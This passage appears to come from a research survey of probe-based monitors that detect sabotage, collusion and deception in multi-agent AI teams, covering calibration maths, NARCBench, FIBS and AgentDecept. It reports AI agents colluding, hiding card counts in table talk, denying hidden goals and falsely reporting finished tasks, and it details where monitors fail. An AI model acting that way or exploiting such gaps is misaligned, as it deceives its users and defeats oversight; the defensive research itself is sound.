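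Batch size may also have contributed. One appendix lists a batch size of 8 for R1-Qwen 8B, but another lists 16. With saboteurs at 16.5%, about 24% of random batches of 8 would contain no saboteur, compared with 6% of batches of 16 and almost none of the batches of 48 used for LFM 1.2B under SFT. An update from a batch without saboteurs can only push the detector towards "honest". No run varied the batch size, so this is also a guess.

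The four collapsed runs used 35 hours of GPU time. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest stopping a run if recall is still zero after a fifth or a quarter of its budget. For ANIL, this check should use recall after the adaptation step, since even the successful SmolLM3 detector had an F1 of zero on seven of the 62 test strategies before adaptation.

### What 75 honest agents per saboteur do to precision

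On the broad query set, recalibration made both SmolLM3 detectors catch more saboteurs and accuse more honest agents:

| Detector | Recall before → after | Precision before → after | Mean change in F1 | Strategies improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | 0.478 → 0.693 | 0.819 → 0.361 | −0.134 | 9 of 62 |
| SFT | 0.476 → 0.497 | 0.470 → 0.398 | −0.033 | 11 of 62 |

To see why precision falls so far, suppose that a query set has N saboteurs and r × N honest agents. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the detector's recall, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of honest agents that it flags. It then makes TPR × N correct flags and FPR × r × N false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

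precision = TPR / (TPR + r × FPR)

Solving for the false-alarm rate gives

FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / (r × precision).

After recalibration, the rate at which ANIL flagged honest agents was 0.693 × 0.639 / (75 × 0.361) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%, compared with about 0.14% before. This rate rose nearly twelvefold, while recall rose by less than half.

With these rates, the formula also gives the precision of the same heads, at the same threshold, for other ratios:

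| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 1:5 | At 1:75 | At 1:1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL, before | 0.478 | 0.14% | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| ANIL, after | 0.693 | 1.6% | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| SFT, before | 0.476 | 0.72% | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| SFT, after | 0.497 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

At a class ratio of 1:5, recalibrating with ANIL greatly increases the detector's recall and reduces its precision by about a tenth, so F1 rises. At 1:75, the same gain in recall comes with a loss of more than half the precision, and F1 falls. At 1:1,000, about 24 of every 25 flags from the recalibrated detector would be false.

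The false-alarm rates and the precision at 1:5 and 1:1,000 were calculated from averages over 62 strategies, not measured directly. Precision is not linear in the underlying rates, so calculating it from averages distorts the results. For ANIL at 1:5, the calculated F1 scores correctly show an improvement after recalibration but are too high: 0.64 before and 0.78 after, compared with measured averages of 0.547 and 0.740.

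The ratio of 1:75 is also uncertain. According to Le Mercier and colleagues, each broad query set contains all 4,318 honest instances from the test part. About 12 saboteur instances per strategy remain after the support set is removed, so the ratio would be closer to 1:360. The false-alarm rates would then be about 0.03% before recalibration and 0.3% after. The increase would still be nearly twelvefold, and precision at 1:5 would be even higher. The calculations here use 1:75, as the researchers do.

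### Correcting for a change of base rate

Statisticians call this prior shift, a change in the share of each class between the data a classifier was fitted on and the data it is used on. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of medical diagnosis. Researchers often train a diagnostic model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so the probabilities of illness it predicts are too high for the general population, where most people are healthy.

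If the examples within each class look the same as before, Bayes' theorem gives an exact correction. Let p be the classifier's probability that an agent is a saboteur, π the share of saboteurs behind that probability, and π′ the new share. The corrected probability weights each class by the ratio of its new share to its old one:

p′ = (π′/π) p / [(π′/π) p + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π)) (1 − p)]

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ removes the denominator:

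p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Taking logarithms turns the factors into a sum. The corrected log-odds are the old log-odds plus

log(π′/(1 − π′)) − log(π/(1 − π)).

This number is the same for every agent, so adding it to a linear probe's bias or to a two-score head's saboteur score corrects the detector without retraining.

Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data in which only the class shares changed. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each of two classes and tested it on sets in which one class made up 10%. The correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

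Le Mercier and colleagues applied the prior correction to the recalibrated ANIL detector, using the 1:1 support set as the old prior. At a class ratio of 1:75, the correction shifts the log-odds by log(1/75) − log(1/1) = −4.32. The detector then flags an agent only if its uncorrected score is at least 75/76, or about 0.987.

The correction mostly replaced false alarms with missed saboteurs. Precision rose from 0.361 to 0.746, but recall fell from 0.693 to 0.300, lower than before recalibration. After the correction, F1 was 0.395. The researchers give no F1 for the uncorrected head in this test, but it was probably already about 0.4, because the detector's F1 before recalibration was 0.547 at 1:5 and should have been no higher at 1:75, and recalibration then lowered it by 0.134.

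#### Why the correction may have gone too far

Le Mercier and colleagues' explanation is that 1:1 was the wrong reference. The support set is balanced, but ANIL's outer loop trains the head to perform well on 1:5 query sets after the adaptation step. If the adapted head's scores reflect a prior of 1:5, the correct shift is log(1/75) − log(1/5) = −2.71, and the detector would flag agents with an uncorrected score above 15/16, or about 0.94. The researchers did not test this shift.

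Their own figures cast some doubt on whether it would be enough. If a shift of −2.71 gave accurate probabilities, −4.32 would be too strict by 1.61, a factor of five in the odds. The detector would then flag an agent only when the true odds that it was a saboteur were at least 5:1, so precision would be at least 0.83. The measured average was 0.746. Averaging may explain the gap, because a common convention counts precision as 0 for any strategy on which the detector flags nobody. The adapted head's scores may also not be accurate probabilities for any prior. Saerens and colleagues note that good estimates of the new class shares depend on reasonably accurate probabilities from the original classifier, which one gradient step on 20 examples does little to ensure.

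If the ANIL run used the weight of 3 on saboteur errors, the reference would also change. Counting each saboteur three times affects the loss as much as tripling their number, so the outer loop would in effect train the head for a ratio of 3:5. The shift would then be log(1/75) − log(3/5) = −3.81, much closer to the −4.32 that the researchers applied, and the choice of reference would explain only a small part of the lost recall.

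Even a perfect correction should be expected to reduce recall somewhat. With accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 minimises the total number of errors. When 75 of every 76 agents are honest, a detector using that threshold flags an agent only when the evidence is very strong. The threshold that gives the best F1 is usually lower.

The correction also depends on the distribution of examples within each class, called the class-conditional density, staying the same. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that methods for changed class priors may fail when these densities change too. In GAMBIT they may well change. The head was trained mostly on older strategies and on only ten saboteur messages of the new kind. The honest instances may also differ, because each contains all four first-phase analyses, including the saboteur's falsified one, and the broad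 query set draws its honest instances from games with many other strategies.

### Whether only the threshold moved

Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the fall in F1 at 1:75 reflects "a shift of the operating point, not a loss of the representation". The operating point is the recall and false-alarm rate that a given threshold produces. If they are right, the recalibrated detector is at least as good as before and only needs a different threshold.

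Recalibration changes only the head, so the representation stays the same. But it changes the head's weights as well as its bias, and the weights determine which agents score higher. Moving the threshold can undo a change in the bias but not a worse ranking of the agents.

The researchers cite recall as evidence, which rose for both detectors and does not depend on the number of honest agents. But lowering the threshold on an unchanged detector also raises recall, so recall cannot show whether the head has become better at telling saboteurs from honest agents.

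The correction test allows a rougher check. ANIL raised about 0.106 false alarms per saboteur in the query set before recalibration and about 0.102 after recalibration and correction, but its recall fell from 48% to 30%. If only the threshold had moved, recall should have stayed about the same. This comparison does not depend on whether the true ratio was 1:75 or 1:360.

These figures seem to show that recalibration worsened the ranking among the highest-scoring agents, which matter most when saboteurs are rare, but differences in score scale could also explain them. The figures combine 62 strategies with five support sets each, and the adapted heads may score on different scales. If so, a single shift of −4.32 could stop the detector from flagging any agents on some strategies and leave many false alarms on others. That would lower average recall even if the ranking had improved on every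 strategy.

AUROC would help settle the matter because it depends only on how the detector ranks the agents. Comparing AUROC before and after recalibration for each strategy would show whether the ranking improved overall. Recall at a fixed low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 1%, would also be useful, because AUROC includes false-alarm rates far too high for practical use. Le Mercier and colleagues report neither measure for their detectors.

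The missing measure also matters for the gain of 0.193 at 1:5. Before recalibration, ANIL's threshold was very high for those query sets, giving a reconstructed precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.48. Lowering it would have caught more saboteurs without any new labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from a lower threshold, and the rest from what the head learned about the new strategy. The study lacks a fair baseline, which would be the original ANIL head with a threshold tuned for 1:5.

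Without recalibration, the ANIL detector raises very few false alarms. When Le Mercier and colleagues ran it during games without a saboteur, it flagged an honest agent once in 3,184 checks.

### Setting a threshold from honest turns

Le Mercier and colleagues recommend recalibrating on the 20 labelled examples and then setting the threshold for the base rate expected in deployment. They say unlabelled honest turns are enough for this, because a team produces them all the time.

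An operator can set the false-alarm rate by running the recalibrated detector on a large number of honest turns and placing the threshold so that only the chosen share of scores lies above it. This works even if the scores are poor probabilities, because it uses only their order. The operator also doesn't need to know whether the head's reference prior is 1:1, 1:5 or something else.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the base rate. Suppose an operator wants a precision of 0.8 and expects a recall of 0.6. With one saboteur per 75 honest agents, the formula for FPR gives 0.6 × 0.2 / (75 × 0.8) = 0.002, or 0.2%. With one per 5, the detector could flag 3% of honest agents and reach the same precision. The operator cannot use honest turns to estimate the base rate or how many saboteurs the detector will catch at the new threshold. Recall measured on the ten saboteurs in the support set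 is also unreliable, because the head has just been trained on them.

Saerens and colleagues describe two ways to estimate an unknown base rate from unlabelled data. One measures how often the classifier flags each class in the training data and works out which mix of classes would produce the flags it raises on the new data. The other, an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, starts from the old base rate and repeats two steps:

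1. Correct every score for the current estimate of the base rate.
2. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.

In their artificial test, five rounds of EM were enough. When the true share of a class was 10%, EM estimated it at 14.7% and the first method at 18.1%. They did not test shares as low as 1.3%, where the estimate depends heavily on a few false alarms. For example, suppose a detector with a recall of 0.693 and a false-alarm rate of 1.6% flags 2.5% of agents at a ratio of 1:75. An operator who believed the false-alarm rate was 1.0% would estimate the share of saboteurs at 2.2% instead of 1.3%. A new strategy makes the estimate even less reliable, because recall on old strategies is a poor predictor of recall on the new one.

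Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate also requires a lot of data. With 3,000 honest instances, the operator gets a 0.2% rate by placing the threshold just below the sixth-highest score, so a few unusual messages can move it noticeably. Each clean turn yields four honest instances, so collecting 3,000 takes 750 turns, or about 38 games.

The honest turns used to set the threshold need no individual labels, but someone must know that they are honest. Suppose an operator instead uses 7,600 unlabelled instances from live play, 100 of them from saboteurs, and sets the threshold so that 0.2% of all instances lie above it. The detector then flags only 15 instances, so even if every flag is correct, it misses 85 of the 100 saboteur instances. Using turns from a period when the team was known to have no saboteurs avoids this problem, but those turns include no replies to falsified analyses.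 Honest agents may score differently when replying to a saboteur's analysis, so the false-alarm rate during an attack could differ from the one the operator chose.

The operator needs to reset the threshold after every recalibration, because recalibration changes the scores of honest agents too. This takes little compute if the operator has stored the hidden states of the honest turns, because only the head has to run again. Le Mercier and colleagues report no results for a threshold set this way.

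## Probes on the suspected agents' own activations

Agent-side probes, which classify the suspected agents' own hidden states, grew out of work on single models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes on one model's activations. The probes generalised to strategic deception such as insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

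Later studies adopted two parts of this method. One is to treat the weight vector of a logistic regression as a direction in the hidden states along which deceptive agents score higher. The other is to ask the agent a short question after it has acted and apply the probe to its answer.

### A lie detector for coding agents

*Telling FIBS* applies such probes to agents that write code and use tools. The probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes to be false. A saboteur that says only true things, like the one in the payroll example, makes no such statements. The follow-up question, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", addresses this problem because an agent that has secretly done something extra would be lying if it answered "No".

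The training set, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of which end in a knowing falsehood. For about three quarters of the transcripts, the researchers took a conversation from an existing dataset and appended a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" with the reply "Yes" or "No". Because "Yes" is a lie after a false answer and "No" is a lie after a true one, the probe can't rely on the word alone and has to learn how the reply relates to the rest of the conversation. Another 18% come from sources in which models wrote lies themselves, for instance in deception games or under pressure to lie. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

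An ordinary linear probe uses one layer and one token. The largest probe in the study, the axial probe, uses six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and all tokens of the last question and answer. These hidden states form a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. The axial probe is a small transformer that repeats two operations:

1. Within each row, every cell gathers information from earlier tokens at the same layer.
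2. Within each column, every cell gathers information from the other layers at the same token.

After both operations, a cell can draw on the whole grid up to its token. The two operations require less computation than comparing every cell with every other. With six layers and 20 tokens, they cover at most 3,120 pairs of cells, while a full comparison covers 14,400.

A simpler probe, EFC, joins the six hidden states at each token and compresses them into a short vector. It then applies a linear classifier to the average of these vectors and to learned features of how their entries vary together across tokens.

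To score an agent's step, the monitor supplies the answer itself, once as "No." and once as "Yes.", and subtracts the probe's score for "Yes." from its score for "No." For example, if the probe gives 0.9 to "No." and 0.2 to "Yes." after a malicious step, the contrast is 0.7. After an honest step, the scores might be 0.3 and 0.8, for a contrast of −0.5. If an unusual context raises both scores equally, the contrast stays the same.

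The main test used SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents are instructed to complete a hidden side task, so the label marks instructed sabotage. The probes use the agent's own hidden states. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that reads the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On a second set of tasks, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

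These margins are small, but the gap was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate, EFC caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a text monitor running on Kimi K3. That result is for the largest Qwen3.5 agent, where the gap was widest. The researchers set each threshold using the test's own negative steps, so the comparison is fair, but a threshold fixed in advance might do worse. The comparison also leaves out some strong text monitors, because commercial providers blocked too many of the monitoring requests.

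A probe that only detected the secret instruction would do badly in this test, because the steps an agent takes before it starts the side task count as negatives, even though the instruction is already in its context.

In another experiment, the text alone could not show whether a model was hiding a goal. The researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. They then compared its false denials with its honest denials of goals it did not have. The axial probe separated the two with an AUROC of 99.7%. It did well on most of eight such models, but reached only 63% on one. Comparing the model's own probabilities for an admission and a denial worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

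### Compromised agents in asynchronous teams

A probe for single agents can monitor a team by scoring each member separately. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used single-agent detectors this way to look for deception in a multi-player game. FIBS includes transcripts from deception games run with that paper's software.

*When Agents Go Rogue* describes AcMAS, which detects compromised agents by analysing each agent's activations locally. The label marks agents under attack, so it does not show whether an agent would turn against its team unprompted.

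Competing systems model the team as a graph, with agents as nodes and communication links as edges, and trace how suspicious behaviour spreads along the links. This works best when all agents act synchronously. In an asynchronous team, one agent may send its third message while another is still replying to the first, so the graph model combines states from different stages of the exchange. AcMAS does not need to align these states because it does not use such a graph.

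| Team | AcMAS, F1 | Graph-based baseline, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Asynchronous | 0.93 | 0.38 |

AcMAS performs about the same in synchronous and asynchronous teams. Its gain over the baseline is larger in asynchronous teams almost entirely because the baseline performs much worse there, so the size of that gain depends on how heavily the chosen baseline relies on timing. The gain of 0.22 in synchronous teams, where timing does not handicap the baseline, is a better estimate of what activations add.

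AcMAS also tries to repair a compromised agent. Other systems usually cut such an agent off, which stops the attack but loses the agent's share of the work. AcMAS instead uses its analysis of the activations to steer the agent back towards normal reasoning. Steering commonly means changing the hidden state h to h + s·v during the computation, where v is a vector and s sets the strength. According to *When Agents Go Rogue*, the repaired teams kept 97% of their task completion while the system blocked nearly all attacks.

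Repairing a flagged agent by steering it, instead of removing it, could make false alarms less harmful. Removing an honest agent loses everything it would have contributed, whereas mild steering may leave its work almost unchanged. However, the operator needs permission to change activations while the model runs, not just to record them.

### Five ways to score a committee

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion by combining the probe scores of a whole team. Their benchmark, NARCBench, uses four agents running on the same model. In a collusion run, two of them first plan in a private channel. All four then talk in public, and the monitor has to tell from this phase whether the run involved collusion. In control runs, no agents collude.

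The benchmark has three parts:

- Core has 50 committee decisions from 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. Two colluders try to steer the vote.
- Transfer has six kinds of task that differ from these committees, such as sabotaging a code review, promoting a stock or slanting a news story.
- Stego has 20 series of blackjack hands. One agent counts cards and hides the count in ordinary table talk, and its partner uses the count to place bets.

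The researchers trained a probe on Core for each model and applied it to Transfer and Stego without further training. It separates colluding from honest agents using the last token of their public messages, at five layers in the middle of the model. Each agent's score is

s = z·d,

where z is its hidden state, rescaled so that each entry has mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data, and d is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. There is no bias term, since adding the same number to every score would not change the ranking.

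The labels mark instructed collusion, and the researchers kept only runs in which both colluders coordinated and carried out the plan. This makes the labels cleaner than GAMBIT's, which mark only the assigned role. But the test excludes half-hearted or clumsy collusion, which might be harder to detect.

Four scores still have to become one number for the run. In the formulas below, s₁ is the highest score and s₄ the lowest.

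- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score: S = s₁.
- Deception Split compares the top two with the bottom two: S = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2.
- The Asymmetry Probe is a logistic regression on four features: the variance of the scores, their range s₁ − s₄, their mean and the Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents' full hidden states in order of score and joins them into one long vector. It compresses this vector to 50 numbers and applies a logistic regression.
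- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' hidden states are. It averages cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) = zᵢ·zⱼ / (|zᵢ||zⱼ|) over the six pairs of agents.

For an invented example, let each hidden state have only two numbers and let d = (0.6, 0.8):

| Agent | z | Score z·d |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| B | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| C | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| D | (−2, 1) | −0.4 |

Peak Suspicion is 2.2. Deception Split is 2.1 − (−0.3) = 2.4. The inputs to the Asymmetry Probe are the variance (1.45), range (2.6), mean (0.9) and split (2.4). Sorted Concatenation starts from the vector (1, 2, 2, 1, 1, −1, −2, 1). The six cosines are 0.80 for A and B, −0.32 for A and C, 0 for A and D, 0.32 for B and C, −0.60 for B and D, and −0.95 for C and D. Activation Alignment is therefore about −0.12.

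If a new topic raised every score by 1, Peak Suspicion would rise to 3.2, but Deception Split would remain at 2.4. If B were an ordinary agent with a score of 0, Peak Suspicion would still be 2.2, but Deception Split would fall to 1.4. Peak Suspicion therefore suits cases with one saboteur in a familiar setting, while Deception Split suits cases with two saboteurs in a new setting.

Deception Split also has a statistical justification if the scores are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², and collusion raises two of them by the same unknown amount. A likelihood-ratio test then compares how well the scores fit one common mean with how well they fit two separate means. In the example, the total squared error is 5.80 with one mean and 0.04 with two, a difference of 5.76, or 2.4². In general, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is S²/(2σ²), so a threshold on Deception Split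 is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio.

The agents' scores are not really independent, because the agents read one another's messages, and the formula assumes exactly two colluders. For a single saboteur, as in GAMBIT, the equivalent would be the top score minus the average of the other three. Rose and colleagues did not test this case. They compare several tests because they know of none that is the most powerful for every group size and signal strength.

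On Core, the four methods that use probe scores reached an AUROC of 1.00 on all four models, and Activation Alignment reached 0.91 to 1.00. The results on new tasks varied much more:

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: Peak Suspicion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Transfer: Deception Split | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Transfer: Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
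| Transfer: Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Transfer: Activation Alignment | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Stego: Peak Suspicion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Stego: Deception Split | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Stego: Asymmetry Probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Stego: Sorted Concatenation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Stego: Activation Alignment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

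The best method for each model reaches at least 0.99 on Stego, but an operator would have to choose a method before seeing the results. Activation Alignment is nearly perfect for GPT-OSS-20B but the worst method for DeepSeek-R1 32B. The Transfer averages for GPT-OSS-20B cover only three of the six kinds of task, because on the others the model refused to collude or its attempts failed the researchers' audit.

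Probes have a clear advantage on Stego, where the public messages look innocent. Given examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs by reading the text.

On Transfer, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of collusion runs when false alarms were limited to 1%. This figure is rough because Transfer has only 36 control runs per model. A single false alarm is a rate of 2.8%, so the 1% limit allows none.

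Detection was also harder in larger teams. With eight agents and two colluders, the best AUROC on Transfer was 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, and Peak Suspicion fell to 0.51. With four colluders among the eight, Sorted Concatenation reached 0.74. Every method remained almost perfect on Stego. Two colluders may be difficult to spot in a larger team because each extra honest agent might also score unusually high.

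More complex probes did not help here. Averaged over the five methods, logistic regression reached 0.81 on new tasks for Qwen3-32B, while a small neural network reached 0.56. But in *Telling FIBS*, the two probes that span layers and tokens reached 0.98 on Kimi K3, compared with 0.89 for an ensemble of linear probes. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. The 50 collusion runs of Core contain at most 200 agents, far too few to fit a complex probe reliably, while the FIBS probes were trained on about 153,000 transcripts.

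Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on agents that were not instructed to collude but sometimes approved each other's work without being able to check it. The best of the five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three performed at chance.

### Concepts that colluders share

An operator cannot tell from a probe score what the model represents. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) examined this directly on NARCBench by translating hidden states into words with the Jacobian lens, a method from Gurnee and colleagues (2026).

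At its last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. W works poorly on hidden states from earlier layers, so the lens first multiplies them by J, a matrix that estimates how a small change at the earlier layer affects the last one, averaged over many prompts. The score of a token c for an earlier hidden state h is then roughly W_c·J·h, where W_c is the row of W for that token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the model is disposed to output, even if it never does. Each token's direction at the earlier layer is given by W_c·J, and the J-space consists of the hidden states that are weighted sums of a few of these directions.

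DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, played every agent. Just before replying, 86 of 100 instructed colluders had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among the top ten in at least one middle layer. When the same agents received honest instructions, 33 of 100 did. Words for remorse distinguished the two groups best, appearing in the top ten for 51 colluders and 3 honest counterparts.

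These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers built the word lists from words that were unusually common in the readouts of the same colluders. Words such as "biased" and "wrong" also have honest uses in a debate, which may explain much of the 33%.

An experiment on the blackjack task tested whether the model uses what the lens shows, which a probe alone cannot establish. In this task, the receiving agent must infer from its partner's remarks whether the card count is negative, neutral or "hot". The researchers swapped the directions for "Negative" and "HOT" in the agent's hidden states at every position except the one that produces the answer. The agent then mistook 57% of negative hands for hot ones, compared with 2% without the swap. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect, so the hidden count influences the agent's decision.

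For detection, Molinari and Bettineschi propose J-PACT, which needs no labelled examples. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the team:

1. For each agent i, it approximates the hidden state as a sum of word directions with positive weights, and calculates the share zᵢ of the total weight that belongs to each word.
2. For each pair, it measures how strongly both agents hold a word by the geometric mean gᵢⱼ = √(zᵢzⱼ), which is zero if either agent lacks the word.
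3. It subtracts the average of g over all pairings of i or j with an outsider, and sets negative results to zero.
4. It averages the results over layers, turns and the words that the pair shares more strongly with each other than with outsiders. The highest-scoring pair gives the score of the run.

Suppose the word "secretly" has a share of 0.09 in agent A, 0.04 in B, 0.01 in C and none in D. For A and B together, g = √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06. The four pairs that match A or B with C or D have g = 0.03, 0, 0.02 and 0, which average 0.0125, so the word contributes 0.06 − 0.0125 = 0.0475. A topic shared equally by all four agents cancels out, because a word with the same share in every agent contributes nothing.

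| Mean AUROC over four models | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-PACT, no labels | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| NARCBench probes | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |

J-PACT performs nearly as well as the trained probes on Core and Stego, but at chance on Transfer. It assumes that honest agents have interchangeable roles. In a code review, three honest reviewers share concepts that the developer does not, and J-PACT cannot distinguish this pattern from a conspiracy. Transfer also supplies only one message per agent. On Core, where agents have similar roles, J-PACT's AUROC rose from 0.781 with one message per agent to 0.921 with three.

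J-PACT also gives some indication of which agents are involved. On Core, in 99% of the collusion runs it flagged, the highest-scoring pair was either the two colluders or the two honest agents. With four agents, a pair and the remaining pair have the same outsiders' average, so the score cannot reliably tell which of the two is colluding. The method can find a lone saboteur only if the honest agents happen to share something that the saboteur lacks.

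### Replaying a transcript through another model

In their detection tests, Molinari and Bettineschi ran each model on NARCBench's released transcripts rather than on its own conversations. The model received the suspected agent's prompt and messages as input, and the probes were applied to the resulting hidden states. The trained probes still reached 0.993 on Core. Evidently, a model that did not write the messages can supply most of the signal, so it must be available from the prompts and messages.

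In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a replay to monitor commercial agents whose activations are inaccessible. They studied deception that nobody had requested. Single agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated applications under pressures such as a corrupted file, a limit on searches or a notice threatening their future use. In one case, an agent had to forward an email with a return label but could not read the attachment. It wrote its own text file under the original name, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

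A language model acting as auditor compared the agents' reports with the record of their actions. It distinguished false claims, omissions of known problems and evasive wording, and did not count honest reports of failure as deception. The share of judged runs with deception ranged from none for Claude Opus 5 and 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers fed the complete transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe for each kind of deception on that model's hidden states, not on those of the suspected agents. They scored each transcript by the highest probe score on any token the agent wrote.

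On real transcripts from Gemini agents, 37 with false claims and 295 without, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. Its recall depended heavily on the threshold:

| False alarms per neutral turn | Recall, false claims | Recall, any deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

With only 37 positive cases, 18.9% is seven transcripts, so these figures are imprecise. The task also suits a replay because each false claim contradicts a tool result earlier in the transcript, and any capable reader can compare the two. The replaying model would have no such evidence against an agent that lied about a private goal, as in the Bird Labs experiment.

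### New tactics, long runs and rare saboteurs

The studies differ in whose hidden states they use, what their labels mark and what receives a score:

| Study | Hidden states | Deception | Unit scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Telling FIBS*, SHADE-Arena | The agent's own | Instructed | One step |
| *When Agents Go Rogue* | Each agent's own | Planted by an attack | One agent |
| Rose and colleagues, NARCBench | Each agent's own | Instructed | One team run |
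| Molinari and Bettineschi, J-PACT | Those of a model replaying the transcript | Instructed | One pair, then the run |
| Zhang and colleagues | Those of a different model replaying the transcript | Spontaneous, under pressure | One transcript |

The ANIL detector in GAMBIT adapts to a new tactic from a small support set, but none of the probes whose training is described here does so. Rose and colleagues train their probes on Core and test them unchanged on the other parts, and J-PACT uses no labels. *Telling FIBS* relies on broad training data instead, and its probes were still improving on SHADE-Arena when that data reached its full size. Broad training requires no confirmed case of a new tactic, but it offers no quick way to fix a probe that misses one.

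The main results also provide little evidence about rare saboteurs. NARCBench runs every scenario once with collusion and once without. AgentDecept is closer to natural conditions because the agents themselves determine how often deception occurs, but 11% of the transcripts in its probe test still contain a false claim. If only one team run in 76 involved collusion, about two of every three flags would be false at 38% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

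False alarms also accumulate over the turns of a long task. The AgentDecept runs average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, 15% of honest runs of that length would have at least one at a rate of 1% per turn, and 56% would at a rate of 5%. But turns in the same run resemble one another, so the alarms would probably cluster in fewer runs.

Rose and colleagues set out a way to control the rate for a whole run, though they leave testing it to future work. It starts from a p-value for each turn, meaning the chance that an honest turn would look at least as suspicious. A formula converts each p-value into a measure of evidence:

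E = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

The monitor multiplies the values of E during the run and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. If honest turns give valid p-values regardless of what happened earlier, the chance of ever raising a false alarm in a run is at most α, however long the run lasts.

For α = 1%, the product has to reach 100. A turn with p = 0.05 gives E ≈ 1.78, so eight such turns in a row are enough. With p = 0.01, E is about 4.45 and four turns are enough. An ordinary turn with p = 0.5 gives E ≈ 0.64 and reduces the accumulated evidence. An agent that is mildly suspicious throughout would eventually raise the alarm, but one that sabotages a single decision and otherwise behaves normally might not. The operator would first have to convert the raw probe scores to p-values by comparing them with scores from a large set of honest turns, much like setting an ordinary threshold.

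## Tests of whether a probe detects intent or something else

Probes perfectly separated collusion runs from honest ones on NARCBench's committee decisions. But only the colluders received an instruction to collude, so a probe could reach the same score by detecting that instruction alone.

A high score can mislead in at least three ways, and each has a control:

- **The label marks an instruction in the prompt.** The control is a matched prompt: test the probe on agents that received the same instruction and did not act on it.
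- **Related scenarios appear in both the training and test sets.** The probe may then rely on details of a scenario, such as the name of the option that colluders push. The control is leave-one-scenario-out testing, which trains the probe on all scenarios but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every scenario.
- **A surface feature, such as message length, tracks the label.** The control is a baseline classifier that uses only such features. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that it detects intent.

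### Agents that refuse the same instruction

Mohsin and Rahman built the matched prompt into 2,500 simulated committee episodes, with Qwen3-14B playing every agent. Some agents receive the colluders' secret instruction plus a sentence saying they have decided not to go along, and they then refuse in the private channel. The main tests score each episode before the vote. After the vote, a rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without using the model.

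A probe trained as in NARCBench, on colluders and ordinary honest agents, did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A reimplementation of the detection step of AcMAS, whose code is not public, flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of ordinary agents.

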